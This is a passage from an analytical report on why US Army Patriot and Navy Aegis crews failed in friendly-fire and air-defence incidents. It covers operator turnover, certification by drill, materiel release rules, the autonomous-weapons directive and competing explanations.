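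The operator also skipped the test that agency policy required the day before. When the system failed, repairs took hours, partly because the manufacturer had few staff on a Saturday. The fault was a broken network cable, which someone taught to check simple things first might have found in time. A second operator might also have found it, but another part of the agency refused the division's first request for one and did not answer its second request.

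In July 2025 GAO recommended that the Secret Service document its training requirements for counter-drone operators, according to DroneXL (2026). Without written requirements, a supervisor cannot easily show that 20 minutes of training is too little. The inspector general has since closed a recommendation about handling requests for extra operators, and the agency planned to add repairs to its policy and training standards by 30 September 2026.

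### Kuwait in 2026

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, although its radar had not detected the drone, according to the Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). No alarm sounded, and the Army assigned no blame, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Survivors' accounts often contradict the Army's, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026), and one survivor has asked Congress for an independent investigation. If the radar did not detect the drone, the operators had no track to overlook, which would make the Port Shuaiba attack different from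 the one at Tower 22.

The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait the next day is not evidence about ground-based air defence crews either. US Central Command initially attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, and Abraham's *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* repeated that description in December. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter aircraft. No inquiry has published findings about the training of that aircraft's pilot.

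## Short postings, constant deployment and certification by drill

The Army's changes to Patriot training after 2003 mostly concerned what soldiers learn. A crew's experience also depends on how long its members stay at the console, how often they practise there and what they must do to be certified. The personnel system moves Patriot soldiers to new postings, their units deploy often, and crews can pass their main certification within six months of arriving.

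### Who sits at the console

A lieutenant or warrant officer normally serves as a battery's tactical control officer, with a sergeant or staff sergeant as the assistant. When Graves and colleagues visited units in the mid-2010s, they saw only lieutenants serving as tactical control officers, and specialists, who rank below sergeants, serving as assistants. In one crew, a private routinely did the assistant's job.

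The schools prepare only some of their students for the control stations. Most graduates of the enlisted course go to other work in a battalion. New air defence lieutenants took a basic course of 18 weeks and three days, but only a fraction of it covered Patriot because most of them were going to units with other weapons. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues had estimated that officers received about four months of Patriot instruction. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest that officers' instruction on the system shrank after the Army board called for more expertise.

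In 2017 Hawley blamed "routine Army personnel practices" for moving operators out of air battle jobs too soon, but he gave no average length of posting. As a rough guide, crew members in the 2019 interviews with Patriot soldiers averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system. That figure covers all their Patriot jobs, so their time at the console was probably shorter.

Promotion causes some of the movement. The officer's seat is a lieutenant's job, so a good lieutenant moves on when promoted to captain. Units also fill posts according to vacancies, commanders' priorities and soldiers' career needs.

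In the Israeli system that Hawley and colleagues described, officers kept working at the console after promotion. Future officers first served as enlisted assistants, initially under supervision. After officer training, they practised in simulators for another year before they could join a crew on alert. Each crew consisted of three officers, who were first lieutenants or captains. American air traffic controllers had a similarly long apprenticeship, which ended only when a mentor judged them ready to work alone. Controllers who moved to another centre had to start the apprenticeship again.

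There are good reasons to rotate officers. A lieutenant who may later command a battalion needs to understand its launchers, maintenance, supply and headquarters, and could not learn all this at one console. Rotation also distributes unpopular postings and the jobs that lead to promotion more fairly than leaving the same people in them for years. Biggs adds that turnover is inevitable and lets a unit train and advance newer people.

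Army aviation avoids the conflict by having two kinds of pilot. Commissioned officers go on to staff jobs and commands, while warrant officers fly for their whole careers. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to develop Patriot operators in a similar way.

Patriot already has suitable people in its warrant officers. The Army selects them from experienced sergeants, preferably with at least two years as a tactical control assistant or in a comparable post, and gives them a 35-week course. Several warrant officers told Graves and colleagues that they had served as tactical control officers, although the researchers saw none doing so. Putting more of them at the console would leave fewer available as technical experts and evaluators, roles the Army also needs them to fill, and lieutenants would lose the chance to learn a job they may later have to oversee.

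Turnover also affects teaching. Each battery had a trainer, but the job was an extra duty, and many trainers received little or no preparation for it. Some commanders chose very knowledgeable people, but in one unit a specialist got the job because of staff turnover and a "knack for teaching".

The Army might be able to limit the damage from crew turnover without changing soldiers' career paths. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same people together. If this held for Patriot, a battery could replace crew members more safely by teaching everyone the same habits of checking and communicating. However, communication training did not improve Patriot crews' performance in the 1997 simulator study.

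### How much practice fits into a posting

Donald Norman's rule of thumb is that becoming an entry-level expert in complex work takes at least 5,000 hours, including school, on-the-job training and simulator time. The figure is not based on measurements of Patriot crews. In Norman's account, learners first gather facts, then turn them into skill through long practice with a coach, and finally reorganise what they know by comparing cases and working out how the whole system fits together. A short posting is most likely to cut off this last stage, which operators need when the screen shows something they have not seen before.

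The example below estimates how much practice an enlisted operator might get before leaving. It assumes two years on a crew, since Hawley gives no figure, and 40 hours a week at school. The other figures come from studies of Patriot training:

- The school course lasts 20 weeks, with at most half of it on the air battle.
- An intermediate simulated battle lasts 45 to 60 minutes. The example uses 60.
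- A certification event before deployment has three or four battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, for up to two weeks. The example uses the highest figures and ten working days.

| Hours of practice | One battle a week in the unit | One battle every working day |
|---|---|---|
| School (10 weeks × 40 hours) | 400 | 400 |
| Unit (100 working weeks) | 100 | 500 |
| Certification before deployment (10 days × 4 battles × 45 minutes) | 30 | 30 |
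| Total | 530 | 930 |
| Share of 5,000 hours | 11 per cent | 19 per cent |

The totals leave out private study, live shifts and the review after each battle. If the crew spent an hour reviewing every battle in the unit, the shares would rise to 13 and 29 per cent, and the operator would still leave far short of Norman's minimum.

The example also suggests that longer postings alone would achieve little. At one battle a week, a third year on the crew adds only 50 hours of practice, whereas practising daily instead of weekly adds 400 hours over two years. Norman's 5,000 hours take two years only for someone who practises full time, and Patriot operators also have equipment to maintain.

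More hours of practice would not necessarily produce better judgement. The 1997 study and RAND's tests of Patriot operators suggest that the variety of the practice and the choice of people matter too. If the Army extended postings without changing the weekly routine, crews would mostly get better at that routine. The strongest case is therefore for keeping capable people in post and giving them frequent, varied practice.

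### What deployment costs and teaches

Trevithick (2025) reported in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* that General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, had called Patriot the service's "most stressed force element". The Army had 15 Patriot battalions, not counting two that only train soldiers. One of the 15 was undergoing a major overhaul, leaving 14 available. Three battalions belonged to forces in the Indo-Pacific and one to forces in Europe, so about ten had to cover everything else. After 2001 the Army had expanded from 33 combat brigades to 54, and Mingus said cuts to air defence had helped make this possible.

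According to Mingus, one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Trevithick identifies it as a unit that had moved there from the Indo-Pacific earlier in 2025, but that unit could not have been there for 500 days by July. Mingus may have meant a different battalion.

Neither gives the training time that the battalion lost, but the example of a two-year posting shows how large the loss could be. A 500-day deployment takes up 68 per cent of the posting. If simulated battles stopped completely during the deployment, the operator who practised weekly would get about 32 hours of practice in the unit instead of 100, and the one who practised daily would get about 158 instead of 500. This is the worst case, because crews may be able to use the training software built into Patriot's consoles between alerts.

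A deployment this long also affects how newcomers learn. Under the rules Biggs described in 2008, soldiers had to complete their main crew certification within 180 days of joining a unit and then renew it regularly. Anyone who joined the battalion early in its deployment would have reached that deadline long before the battalion went home. The battalion would have had to train beginners while defending a real site, when its best operators were needed on shift.

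Deployed crews do gain experience. A soldier who worked an eight-hour shift on each of 500 days would spend 4,000 hours at the console, close to Norman's minimum. Much of that time would require no decisions, and there would usually be no coach to point out mistakes. Those hours can still teach an operator how the real system behaves, as soldiers said in the 2019 interviews. Units at home can lose experience, as the PDB-7 test unit did when many of its operators moved to units about to deploy.

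Recent fighting has given some crews experience that no simulator can provide. On 23 June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot units defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon said that American crews had never fired so many Patriot interceptors in one salvo. During the 2026 war with Iran, air defence soldiers and their equipment came under attack in the Middle East, and the Army began working on better protection for them, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Working To Better Protect Its Air Defenses*. Crews who are targets have to practise moving, hiding and spreading out, which leaves less time to practise the air battle unless the Army adds training hours.

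Combat experience can also be too narrow, as Patriot's focus on ballistic missiles after the 1991 war showed. Veterans of the fighting with Iran will be valuable instructors, but the Army could repeat that mistake if it builds its scenarios mainly around Iranian missile attacks.

### Whether a larger force would help

Mingus said the Army planned to add three Patriot battalions, and a fourth to help defend Guam, but Trevithick notes that Mingus gave no timetable. In the long run, more battalions should mean fewer deployments for each one and more time to train at home. At first, however, the Army will have to take experienced people from existing battalions to staff the new ones.

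If the number of experienced operators stayed the same while the force grew from 15 battalions to 19, each battalion would have about 21 per cent fewer of them. The Guam battalion will have its own fixed task, so the number of battalions available for other missions would rise from 14 to 17. If demand did not change, each of these would deploy about 18 per cent less, a slightly smaller reduction than the one in experienced operators.

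Existing units would lose experienced people as soon as the Army moved them to set up the new battalions, but would get no relief from constant deployment until those battalions were ready to deploy. A battery needs three control station crews to operate around the clock, so four battalions with four batteries each would need 48 crews. The Army could reduce the effect by training these crews before it opened the battalions, but the instructors would have to come from the same small group of experienced people.

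New equipment may ease the strain sooner. Mingus expected a new radar and the IBCS network to make 15 battalions worth about 30, because the radar has a longer range and covers every direction, and units could spread out instead of deploying as whole batteries. His estimate is about the area the equipment can defend. The effect on crews depends on how many soldiers each smaller site needs, and operators will first have to learn the new system.

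### What crews and ships have to pass

Under the 2008 rules, a Patriot soldier had to pass the basic gunnery tables within 90 days of joining a unit, and Table VIII, the certification that allows a unit to deploy, within 180 days. Crews took Table VIII in daylight and renewed it every 180 days until they passed the advanced tests. They took the last of these, Table XII, at night with harder scenarios and repeated it every year. The battalion that Hawley and Mares studied allowed 270 days to reach Table XII.

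Table VIII tests much more than the air battle. According to *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training* (Robertson, 2014), it includes choosing a site, setting up the system safely and establishing communications. Crews must also pack up, move and rejoin the network within set times. To stay certified, a battery needed at least 14 qualified crews and teams, including five for the launchers and two for reloading missiles. Only two of the 14 were control station crews who fight the air battle.

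Biggs compared these rules with the Navy's rules for certifying Aegis ships in ballistic missile defence, one of about 20 mission areas in which a cruiser or destroyer had to certify.

| | Patriot battery | Aegis ship |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | The unit's brigade, often with evaluators from other battalions | A separate training organisation, with a representative of the ship's immediate superior |
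| Main test | Timed movement and set-up, then a simulated air battle with equipment faults | A series of increasingly complex simulated battles |
| Requirements for people | A minimum number of certified crews | Fully qualified watch teams and graduates of at least 80 per cent of the required schools |
| Preparation for turnover | Loss of certification if too few crews remain | A written plan for replacing people over the coming year |
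| Items scored | More than 300, none recorded as a number | 239, of which 17 recorded as numbers |

The Navy also examined whether a ship's own instructors could train and assess the crew. This ability matters when people keep leaving, because a ship with good instructors can rebuild a team at sea. Patriot batteries needed the same ability, but their trainers did the job as an extra duty.

Both systems relied heavily on assessors' judgements about whether the crew had done each task properly. Neither certificate showed how far a crew exceeded the minimum standard. In Biggs's example, one unit has a maintainer with four years' experience and a previous deployment, while another has a maintainer with less than a year's experience. Both units can hold the same certificate and report the same readiness.

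Commanders use the Army's general list of 14 measures for air defence engagements to develop standards for their units. Several of the measures count enemy aircraft destroyed or deterred, and others time how quickly a unit warns, fires or reloads, but none counts friendly aircraft that the unit fires on. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the unit followed the rules of engagement, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed theirs. A crew could therefore do well on these measures in an exercise even if it fired on a friendly aircraft, the mistake that mattered most in 2003.

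### How a pass came to stand for competence

Units must regularly report their readiness, and senior commanders use the reports to decide which units can deploy. A Patriot battery with too few certified crews loses its certification, so when someone leaves one of its two control station crews, the commander needs a replacement quickly. Hawley and Mares thought this reporting might make the 180-day and 270-day deadlines a practical necessity. But the deadlines fit what commanders must report rather than how long people take to become good at the job.

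Crews preparing to certify often repeated a drill until they got it right. Graves and colleagues thought this mainly taught them to remember and apply procedures. According to Hawley, before 2003 passing the drills became the working measure of both successful training and a crew's readiness to go on shift. A commander using that measure would see a unit full of qualified crews and have little reason to ask for more training.

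Opinions of the certificate still differ. The evaluator who spoke to the U.S. Army said Table VIII shows that a unit is "trained and ready to assume a real world mission". People whom Hawley and Mares interviewed called it a "learners permit". Both views can be right if the evaluator means that the unit can set up, communicate and fight an ordinary air battle, and the critics mean that it may not cope with a confusing one. But the Army deploys crews with this certificate to places where confusing situations occur. School graduates were also supposed to arrive having met the standard for the previous step, Table IV, but unit trainers generally thought they had not.

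Certification at sea has a similar limit. Certified ships normally go on to train with their strike group, but Biggs noted that an urgent mission could send one to sea without that advanced training. Gettysburg trained with its group only briefly and then spent much of its time apart from the carrier.

The services still have good reasons to use standard drills. A crew that cannot start its radar or reload a launcher is useless however good its judgement, and people do such tasks faster and more safely after practising a fixed sequence. The gunnery tables also stop soldiers from attempting work beyond their skill. A common checklist is fairer to crews, because an evaluator from another battalion has less room to favour friends or invent new demands. Even Hawley and Mares, who thought drills unsuitable for teaching the air battle, wanted crews to master routine operations before facing surprises.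 The Army board's complaint about "rote drills" is therefore best understood as an objection to training that ends with drills.

By the mid-2010s, the Army had a certification that went further. A team from its main air and missile defence headquarters tested battalions before they went overseas. Graves and colleagues watched two of these events, in which experienced evaluators used scenarios based on the gunnery tables but added unexpected situations, sometimes during the battle. Role players acted as higher headquarters, and the scenarios reflected the friendly and enemy forces in the region where the unit was going. After each battle, the evaluators reviewed the crews' performance and changed later scenarios to work on their weaknesses.

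These events were much closer to what the Army board and Hawley's team had wanted, and they show that a certification can test judgement as well as procedure. But they lasted two weeks at most, came late in a unit's preparation and concentrated on the intense battles that crews would face if a war began. A crew can do well in a simulated battle of this kind and still have little practice at holding fire when almost everything in the sky is friendly, as it was in 2003.

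## Rules that oblige someone to act on a training finding

A Patriot battery with too few certified crews loses its certification, so its commander has to act. When a test shows that the Army's training standard is too low, it is much less clear who has to act. The 2006 test of Patriot's PDB-6 software produced findings about both the equipment and the training, and the Army's rules treated the two very differently.

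### Two findings from one test

If evaluators find that the software drops tracks, the finding goes to the programme manager because it is an equipment fault. To issue the software before fixing the fault, the manager needs a conditional materiel release and must file a "get well" plan to get one. The U.S. Army's *Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2004) requires the plan to list each fault, who is responsible for it, how soldiers should work around it and when it should be fixed. Hawley writes that the Army's evaluator then monitors progress. A shortage of money may still delay the repair, but there will be a record of the delay.

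If the evaluators also find that crews cannot manage the software, responsibility for the problem is split between the training command and the commands that units belong to, such as Forces Command. The evaluator of PDB-6 judged that it could tell these commands about the problem but could not require a plan from them. According to Hawley, the commands did not even have to acknowledge the finding. He believed only the operations chief at Army headquarters could order them to act.

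| | Equipment fault | Training fault, on Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Programme manager | Nobody, unless Army headquarters orders it |
| By when | A target date for each fault, with full release as a goal within three years | No date |
| Who checks | The Army's evaluator | Nobody outside the commands concerned |
| What follows if they do not | Release stays conditional, and a senior council reviews it after three years | Nothing specified |

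### What the release rules required on training

Hawley is probably right that the evaluator could not give orders to the training command, but the release rules did cover training to some extent. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the Army reissued the regulation in February 2006, so the 2004 text was no longer in force during the test. The 2004 and 2013 versions contain much the same training requirement, so the 2006 version probably did too.

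Before a release, the training command had to state that its schools could adequately support the new equipment, so it was judging its own schools. It could truthfully make that statement if the schools had lessons, instructors and simulators ready for their usual course, even if the new software demanded more skill than the course was meant to teach. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 did demand more. Commanders receiving the equipment had a general duty to provide trained people, but the release requirements did not include a similar statement about training in units.

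The programme manager was responsible for one kind of training, new equipment training, and had to budget for it. The manager was therefore partly responsible for some of what Hawley's team saw in 2006, when the test unit completed its training events without reaching the goals, and those problems could have gone into a get-well plan. But for a full release the manager only had to show that "provisions" existed for this training, and a schedule would satisfy that condition regardless of what the crews had learned.

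Two officials could also have objected to the release. A conditional release required a general from the command due to receive the equipment to accept the known faults in writing and sign a statement that the need was urgent. The evaluator could disagree with a release, and the head of Army Materiel Command decided any dispute that could not be settled at a lower level.

The evaluator could have tried to delay PDB-6 until someone produced a training plan. But a delay would have put pressure on the programme manager, who did not run the schools, and left soldiers with older software that had known faults. These drawbacks also gave the general little reason to refuse PDB-6.

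### How the rules have changed

The U.S. Army (2013) tightened the equipment requirements when it revised the regulation. Managers now had to close every condition in a get-well plan within three years, where the earlier text had set only a goal, and had to show whether they had money for each repair. For training, the revision kept the schools' own statement. If later versions also kept it, the statement did not stop the Army from issuing PDB-8, even though the test office had judged its operators' training inadequate.

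Under both versions, a software change also had to go through the more demanding release process if it affected a quarter or more of a course's content. This links upgrades to training, but the threshold measures only how much of the course changes. An upgrade that lets the computer make one more decision could change few lessons and still make the operator's job much harder.

In July 2026 the Army replaced the process, which by then was set out in regulation AR 770-3. McCallum (2026) describes the new policy in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*. He leads the Army's work on materiel release, so he is well informed but has a stake in the policy's success. Programmes used to start with a long checklist and argue for removing items. They now choose the requirements they consider relevant from a library, and agree early with specialists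 in areas such as safety and testing on what evidence they will need.

The Army tried this approach for six months in a pilot of 26 programmes, some of which served as a control group. Participants reported faster decisions and less paperwork, and one drone programme delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner. McCallum does not report how well soldiers could use the equipment or mention operator training. Under the new system, a Patriot programme could agree on a crew standard with the air defence school before a test, which would be better than the old statement. But the programme could also leave out operator training if the policy treats training as another optional item.

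The policy also moves approval from the commander of an Army organisation that supported the equipment in service to a portfolio acquisition executive, who is responsible for delivering a whole group of related weapons. The U.S. Army's *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities* describes six organisations under these executives and lists their work as requirements, buying, testing and sustainment, without including training.

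Even so, the new structure may let a training finding reach someone who can act on it in fewer steps. The executives report to Transformation and Training Command on requirements and to the Army's acquisition chief on buying, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. The air defence school belongs to the same command, so the head of that command could hear about a training fault from the executive and order the school to correct it, but could not give such an order to units under other commands. An executive whom the Army judges on fast delivery also has less reason than an outsider to delay a release because of poor training.

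### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomy in the weapons of every service. It requires the services to establish training, tactics and doctrine for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It also requires controls and displays that make sense to trained operators.

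These duties fit the problems of Patriot crews well, and the heads of the military departments, who have authority over both schools and units, must carry them out. But the directive uses the word "periodically" instead of setting a deadline, and it does not define adequate training by what a crew must be able to do. It also does not require a service to withdraw or restrict a weapon already in use when its operators are poorly trained.

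The directive's strongest check is a review by senior Pentagon officials, before development and again before fielding. The second review covers whether operators are adequately trained. However, the Pentagon exempts systems that people supervise and that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, which describes Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles. The exemption removes the only requirement that an outside official be satisfied with the training before the weapon is fielded. It makes sense for defences that have to react within seconds, and the general duty to train still applies.

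It can also be unclear which requirements apply to a new weapon. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A service might therefore avoid the senior review by classifying a system as semi-autonomous, even if its crew has little time to do more than approve the computer's choice.

### Tracking recommendations

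When auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) make a recommendation to an agency, the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about it. The agency does not have to agree with the recommendation. GAO follows each recommendation for several years, and agencies typically carry out about three-quarters of them within four years.

A high implementation rate is good for advice that nobody has to follow, but it does not show whether agencies carried out the difficult recommendations. In 2014 the Army had dealt with 14 of the 23 earlier Patriot recommendations that the Pentagon's test office was tracking, or 61 per cent. If the Army had then dealt with everything except operator training, the rate would have risen to 96 per cent, but crews would have been no better prepared.

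Tracking also depends on what auditors and testers accept as a reason to close a recommendation. The Pentagon's inspector general could quickly close its recommendation for a single counter-drone policy because it only had to confirm that the policy existed. The test office stopped listing the recommendation on Patriot training in 2018, although the shortfall continued. To show that training has improved, someone would have to test crews again on different scenarios of similar difficulty, not just write a memorandum describing a new course.

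### Laws passed after the 2017 collisions

After the Fitzgerald and McCain collisions, Congress put several requirements into law, mainly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. Officers in key watch positions must keep a career record of their hours on watch and the manoeuvres they have carried out. Inspectors must examine ships at short notice, and the Navy must publish an unclassified report on the results each year. Ships may stay based overseas for no more than ten years at a time. Congress also required the Navy to report when a ship has less than 90 per cent of the crew it needs, or when sailors with the right skills and rank fill less than 87 per cent of the positions it needs filled.

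These laws are more specific than the Army's release rules. An admiral can more easily dispute whether training is adequate than whether a ship has been in Japan for eleven years. Short-notice inspections also give a crew less time to rehearse.

The staffing law shows the limits of a duty to report. In late 2020 the average shortage of enlisted sailors was 15 per cent, which would put the average ship below the 90 per cent level if the two measures are comparable. Congress could learn which ships were short of people, but the Navy still had to recruit, train and retain sailors.

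The laws also deal mainly with the kind of accident that prompted them. A record of watch hours may show that an officer has had too little practice steering a ship through traffic, but not whether an Aegis team can recognise a friendly aircraft when its identification equipment fails. The Navy could have met all these requirements and still sent USS Gettysburg to the Red Sea after only two days of the joint practice its strike group had planned.

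### Training as a performance requirement

Another approach is to make training a requirement that a weapon must meet before the military accepts it. The Army tried this with Future Combat Systems, a programme begun in the early 2000s to build a family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors. It made training a key performance parameter, which meant officials could reconsider or cancel the programme if it failed to meet the training requirement. Brooks and colleagues recommend the programme as a model for later weapons. The Army had considered training from the outset and planned to build it into the equipment. The engineers also worked with training specialists to track which technologies were ready.

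The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, mainly because of its cost and doubts about whether its vehicles suited the wars the Army was fighting. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the training requirement failed. But the Army never fielded the full family of systems, so nobody learned whether crews would have been better prepared or whether the training would have kept up with later upgrades. It is also uncertain whether officials would have held back a weapon costing billions of dollars only because it missed its training requirement.

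The requirement also centred on embedded training, software that lets soldiers practise on their own equipment. Patriot's poorly rated built-in software had shown that a manufacturer can deliver a training mode without producing a competent crew. A stricter requirement could be, for example, that an ordinary unit must identify a set share of mislabelled aircraft after its normal training. But a manufacturer might then fail because the Army supplied badly prepared soldiers, so both sides would first have to agree on who was responsible for the crew.

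### The case against binding rules

If a release requires a statement that training is adequate, someone will write one even if it isn't. MANPRINT's requirement that specialists combine their findings also existed mostly on paper, according to Hawley. A rule based on crews' test results would be harder to satisfy this way, though units might then prepare for the test and little else, as many already do for certification.

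Binding rules can also delay weapons that troops need. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a directive to speed up counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the task force in charge, who said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a further memo was meant to shorten the approvals needed to buy and field counter-drone weapons. The deaths at Tower 22, where the base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, make this urgency understandable. A commander might reasonably accept a half-trained crew if the alternative were to have no working defence.

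This objection is strong against a rule that bans any release until crews are fully trained, but much weaker against a get-well plan for training. For equipment, such a plan lets the Army issue a weapon early in return for a promise to correct known faults by a set date. The same arrangement for training would add some paperwork, but units could have the weapon at once, and the schools and commands would have a deadline for correcting the training problems.

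The remaining objection is that commanders need discretion to divide limited time among many tasks. In 2006 the Army's test command told the service's second most senior officer that it had found no sign that units could spare the time, money or people to train adequately on a group of new digital command systems. If each system had come with a binding training requirement, commanders would have had to break some of the requirements or pretend to meet them.

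A rule could leave that choice to commanders and still hold someone responsible for it. A general already has to sign for known equipment faults in a conditional release. The Army could likewise require a named officer to accept in writing that crews are not ready for certain situations, and to state what will protect friendly aircraft in the meantime. Patriot's managers accepted the risk of leaving operator training unchanged in 2014, but the public record did not identify them. Vice Admiral Wikoff signed a judgement of the risks aboard Gettysburg, but only after the ship had shot down the jet.

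## Which explanations fit the cases

Investigators and researchers have blamed many things for the crews' failures. The table compares five cases on the factors they mention most often.

| Factor | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Patriot tests, 2006–2017 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Tower 22, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided authority over training | Little sign of it | Yes | Yes | Yes, between ship, strike group and fleet | Unclear |
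| Too little time, money or staff | Yes, missed exercises | Yes, training cuts after 1991 | Yes | Yes, joint practice cut to two days | Yes, long shifts and few weapons |
| Too much trust in the system | No | Yes | Apparently less than in 2003 | Yes, in the identification equipment | No |
| Faulty or limited equipment | Awkward displays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier warnings | Few public ones | Yes, in tests | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, weeks of faults | Yes, a threat report that night |
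| Action against individuals | Censure withdrawn | Reprimand proposed | None known | Undisclosed | Four officers faced discipline |

Every case involved a shortage of some kind and equipment that made the crew's job harder. This doesn't prove that either caused the failures, because most military units are short of training time, yet few shoot down friendly aircraft. Nobody has compared these crews with similar crews who did well. The table is more useful for ruling explanations out. For example, too much trust in a computer cannot explain the Vincennes or Tower 22, because neither crew showed it.

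### Sorting the failures by the four gaps

The Institute for Defense Analyses uses four labels. "Knowledge" means there is no proof that a training practice works. The other three describe a failure to apply a proven practice ("awareness"), to make it work ("implementation") or to commit to it ("commitment"). Brooks and colleagues did not apply the labels to Patriot's individual failures, but the cases fit them roughly as follows.

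| Gap | Patriot | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How to keep crews alert through day-long shifts | How to teach sailors to challenge a superior's mistake |
| Awareness | Assessments before 2003 did not discuss the Vincennes | None clear, since the Navy had paid for the research itself |
| Implementation | Test unit completed its training events in 2006 without reaching the goals | Computer courses for new officers, 2003 to 2012 |
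| Commitment | No money to fix training in 2014 | Gettysburg's joint practice cut from ten days to two |

Patriot's main problem changed over time. Before 2003, many of the people responsible may not have known what research on automation implied for their crews, although Hawley says he warned some of them in 1992. After his team's reports and the findings of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), ignorance was no longer a plausible excuse, so the later failures are mostly commitment gaps.

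The term "commitment gap" describes inaction without explaining it. Its definition covers policy, cost, schedule "or other factors", which could include almost anything that might stop an organisation from acting on what it knows. The other explanations are attempts to identify what stopped the organisation.

### Divided authority

If divided authority were the main cause, problems that one command could fix alone would tend to disappear, while those that needed several commands to agree would persist. Patriot's history after 2003 fits this pattern well. The air defence school added past incidents to its lessons, which it could do by itself. Keeping operators at the console for longer required the personnel system and the units to cooperate, and it had not happened by 2017.

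Hawley described this pattern in 2007 with a ladder of problems borrowed from the engineer Kim Vicente. The bottom rung is physical problems, such as the size and weight of equipment. The next rungs are the information a person needs, how a crew works together, and the organisation's culture and staffing, with policy, budgets and regulations at the top. Problems get harder to solve towards the top, which is labelled "Very Hard/Impossible" in the diagram. Hawley's team found that separate budgets, command policies and people protecting their own areas of control were obstructing training improvements lower on the ladder.

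Divided authority may also explain why the military did not fix known faults in its encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system before 2003. IFF works only if ships, aircraft and ground batteries from several services all maintain their part of it, so it has the same problem of shared responsibility as crew training.

The Navy is the main counterexample. The Chief of Naval Operations was responsible for both ships and training after the Vincennes shootdown, which probably helped the Navy respond so thoroughly. But the same authority could also cut training across the Navy, and fifteen years later the Navy closed the classroom course for new surface officers.

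The Army also had leaders with authority over both the schools and the programme offices. Its test command told the vice chief of staff in 2006 that units could not spare the time to train properly on new digital command systems. Divided authority explains why a school or a programme office could not solve such problems alone, but not why the leaders above them left the problems unsolved.

### Programme schedules

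A manager who must deliver an upgrade on time has a reason to treat crew errors as someone else's problem, and Hawley saw this happen with the PDB-6 software. In 2017 he added that the usual way of buying weapons makes this problem worse. Officials settle detailed requirements first, then move through development, testing and fielding in what he calls an "irreversible waterfall". By the time ordinary soldiers operate the system in a test, changing the design is expensive and more training looks like a cheap remedy.

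This explanation fits the Patriot case but not the Navy ones. Gettysburg lost most of its joint practice because the strike group was short of supply ships, not because a programme manager decided to cut it. A weapons programme did not close the Navy's officer course either.

A broader version, that organisations cut training whenever they are short of time or money, fits every case, but it doesn't explain why they cut training rather than something else. One likely reason is that the damage is hard to see. A missing spare part stops a radar immediately, while a poorly trained crew may go for years without meeting a situation it cannot handle.

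### Rare accidents and weak feedback

Patriot has been in service for more than 42 years, and the two known cases of American crews shooting down friendly aircraft with it happened within 11 days of each other. If the head of the air defence branch serves for two years, the chance that a randomly chosen term includes that episode is about 2 ÷ 42, or 5 per cent. A commander who cut training would almost always leave without such a shootdown on their record, and one who protected it would have little evidence that the spending had helped.

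Organisations can also learn from near misses, but these are ambiguous. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz pointed out in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) that a pilot's near collision is evidence both of danger and of the ability to escape it. Patriot's close calls in the 1991 Gulf War were ambiguous in the same way, and the Army became more confident in automatic mode after them.

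Weak feedback is only part of the explanation, because even frequent feedback apparently does not help much if nobody has the time or staff to respond. Between 2006 and 2017, the Army got four unfavourable test results on operator training without having to wait for an accident. The Navy gets feedback on ship handling every day, but its crews' basic skills still declined before the 2017 collisions. After the carrier Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship in February 2025, investigators directly compared the accident with those collisions, according to Breaking Defense. A senior official replied that the Navy had learned from 2017.

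Friendly-fire incidents may also soon become harder to count. In December 2026 an American F-16 crashed after another American aircraft fired on it in the Middle East. The Pentagon's spokesman then announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Associated Press). The crash is not evidence about ground or ship crews, but anyone compiling a record of such incidents will have to search for both terms.

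### Blaming individuals

The cases give mixed support to the idea that blaming individuals keeps an organisation from learning. If it did, the services should have learned most when they punished nobody. The Vincennes case fits, because the Pentagon withdrew the only letter of censure and the Navy then paid for years of research. After the 2003 shootdowns, however, US Central Command disciplined nobody, and the Army still left its courses at roughly the same length. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the investigators mostly blamed the captain, but the Navy also spent tens of millions of dollars repairing Aegis.

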